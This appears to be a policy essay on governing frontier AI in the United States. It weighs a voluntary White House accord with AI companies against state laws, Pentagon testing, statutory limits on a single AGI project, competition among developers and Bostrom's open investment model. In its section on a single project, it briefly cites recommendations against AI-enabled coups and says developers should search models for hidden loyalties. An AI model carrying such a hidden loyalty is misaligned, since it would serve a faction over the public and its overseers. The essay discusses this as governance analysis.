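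The executive can still delay a model with export controls or try to blacklist a company, as Anthropic learned, and it can choose when to use these tools. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic spent much of 2026 suing the administration. There is no evidence that the task force treats the two companies differently, but without a written penalty, unequal treatment would be hard to prove.

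The White House's AI task force has until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Eisenhower relied on a similar council to question weapons makers. Trump set up the present council in 2025 with David Sacks, a technology investor, as one of its chairmen.

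### A promise compared with a law

The administration prefers this kind of arrangement. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The government's cybersecurity tests are also voluntary, and officials have no authority to approve or block a model's release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

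| | White House Accord | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply | The six companies that signed | Every developer above a set size |
| Outside audit | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for results | Every year from 2028, in Illinois only |
| Incident reports | To a system that a Pentagon official is building | To the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
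| Penalty for a breach | None stated | Fines |
| Who can end it | The president, or any company for itself | The state legislature, Congress or a court |

The accord's one large advantage is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. Congress could not have moved that fast. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that new technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI, and that agreement was "elusive". A law written in 2024 might by now require the wrong tests.

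Voluntary promises can also lead to a law. Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and Basu notes that its text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". But the accord could also delay a law, because legislators who don't want to vote on AI can say the companies are already dealing with it. If Congress doesn't take up the accord's four layers in 2027 and add penalties, that will be evidence of such a delay.

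The last row of the table matters most for democratic control. The president and six companies made the bargain and can drop it, and neither Congress nor a court has a role. If a failure embarrassed both sides, both would have reason to keep quiet about it. A statute, by contrast, gives rights to people outside the bargain, such as a whistleblower who loses a job or an attorney general from the other party.

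Trump cited the complexity of AI models as a reason for leaving the companies to police themselves, saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He accurately described the problem in Eisenhower's second warning, about the scientific-technological elite, but this is a poor argument for self-policing. It applies equally to nuclear reactors, which government inspectors visit every day.

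Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race among companies would reduce the risks. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### Public expertise and oversight of the military

Several proposals would strengthen the government's own ability to oversee AI programs. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology "at breakneck speed". It argues that military AI could endanger lives and civil liberties without oversight and safeguards. An obvious place to start is the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose staff the defense secretary cut by half in 2025.

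The main objection to more oversight inside the Pentagon is that the officials it would constrain can also remove it. The defense secretary did not need a vote in Congress to shrink the testing office. Congress could set a minimum number of staff by law, but even an office with 94 people can have a director who never asks hard questions. Officials will also argue that delay in wartime leads to deaths, which is sometimes true, but that is a better reason to test early than to skip testing.

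Toh and Mullins want to go further and rebuild the government's ability to develop and maintain parts of its AI infrastructure itself. They would begin with the data systems that models learn from and turn into battlefield intelligence. They don't want the Pentagon to stop buying commercial technology, and they accept that building public expertise would be inefficient and expensive at first. They point out that government planners dictated the terms of weapons production to industry in the Second World War, and that the government gave up much of its own capacity from the late 1970s onward.

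Public AI capacity would help the government judge what it buys, which it has been unable to do for most of the history of defense contracting, and would make it easier to change suppliers. But Toh and Mullins present it as a way to restore democratic control, and public capacity is only democratic if the public controls the government that has it. A Pentagon that could run and improve its own models would no longer have to worry about a company refusing a use, as Anthropic did. The dependence on companies that Toh and Mullins want to end also restrains the state, although unreliably and through companies that nobody elected.

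A partial answer is to put some of the new experts outside the executive branch. Congress could reopen the Office of Technology Assessment or give the Government Accountability Office a team that can test frontier models, with clearances and a right to see classified versions. Such a team could not run a surveillance program, because it would have no soldiers, police or operational data. It would cost very little by AI standards. Its biggest difficulty would be competing for staff with companies that pay several times as much.

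### Written safeguards for a single project

If the United States merged its leading laboratories into one AGI project, Congress could write limits into the law that created it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends several that would apply. Models in government should not serve partisan interests. The armed forces should buy AI from more than one provider, and no single person should direct enough military AI to seize power. Developers should look for hidden loyalties in their models. The paper also recommends against a single project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

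Hadshar and Davidson raised the strongest objection, which is that later policy can undo such rules. A project's leaders would be most tempted to seek such a change in an emergency, when Congress is most likely to agree. They could also ignore the rules, as the president ignored the notice requirement for inspectors general.

Rules that require consent beforehand are harder to override than bans, however, because one person can block an action by withholding consent, while a ban works only if somebody notices a violation and acts. For example, the project could divide the credentials for changing or copying the model among several people, so that no one could do it alone. But a president who could replace all of those people would soon have all the credentials.

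Congress would have trouble keeping a veto for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give one of its chambers a veto over executive decisions, so courts would probably strike down a law that let a committee approve each new model. Congress could instead fund the project in stages. Each larger training run would need a new appropriation, and the project would end if Congress did nothing.

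Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting a single project's lobbying and earnings. A project with no equal could become extremely rich, and it would know more than anyone else about the subject it was lobbying on.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from banks, are a useful precedent. They had private shareholders, a public mission and charters from Congress. They were among the biggest lobbyists in Washington and held off stricter supervision for years. When they nearly collapsed in September 2008, a federal regulator took control and ordered them to stop all lobbying. From 2012, the Treasury took nearly all of their profits for several years. The government can therefore restrict both the lobbying and the profits of a partly public company, but in this case it did so only after the companies had failed and no longer had the power to resist.

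A lobbying ban also wouldn't cover many of the people who would defend the project. Chip suppliers, data center builders and investors could still lobby for it, and the officials who run it would testify to Congress as part of their jobs, which wouldn't count as lobbying. Under a cap on earnings, managers who can't keep a profit may try to make the organization bigger instead. Private investors would also lose interest, which would leave the project more dependent on the Treasury and its managers more determined to protect its budget.

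### Several developers

Keeping several frontier developers in competition would avoid most of these problems, since rivals can expose misconduct and the government can change suppliers. Congress and the executive can preserve this competition in familiar ways, by blocking mergers, dividing orders among companies and requiring that the military's data and software work with more than one model.

The chief objection is that competition encourages companies to take risks. Months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models, and executives called for faster testing, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarizes. The company then did not carry out the appropriate security checks. One would expect a race to produce this kind of failure, though the report does not prove that pressure from rivals caused it. A single project could wait,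 at least if it was confident of being ahead of China.

Competitors also don't always restrain one another, as the Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic showed. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one". Cooperation on safety is welcome, but it becomes a problem if the companies also agree not to criticize each other's government work. Antitrust law could forbid such an agreement while still allowing the companies to cooperate on safety.

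### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership instead of dividing the work. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the government, and people and institutions all over the world could buy shares. He argues that this would be more inclusive than a project like the Manhattan Project and easier to set up than an international body. The model is close to what already exists, so it could work even if AGI arrives soon.

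Foreign shareholders could make it harder to keep a coalition closed. A government that seized a company or turned it against other countries would be taking property from investors in those countries, some of which could be allies. Companies that sell shares to the public also have to publish accounts and describe their risks, and they can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a disclosure that a secret project would have no reason to make.

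But people with more money can buy more shares, and so more votes. The same prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, at which 1% of the company would cost over $20 billion. Many technology founders also hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Millions of small shareholders would get part of the profit but almost no say, and they would lose money whenever the government slowed the company down.

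The most serious objection is that property rights might not protect the company once AGI becomes militarily decisive. The company's offices, staff and many of its data centers would still be in the United States, within reach of the president. Property rights would restrain the government as long as it expected to need foreign investors and allies, but it might not expect to need them if it believed it was about to gain a lasting advantage over every other country. It could then take the company and pay the shareholders whatever it thought fair.
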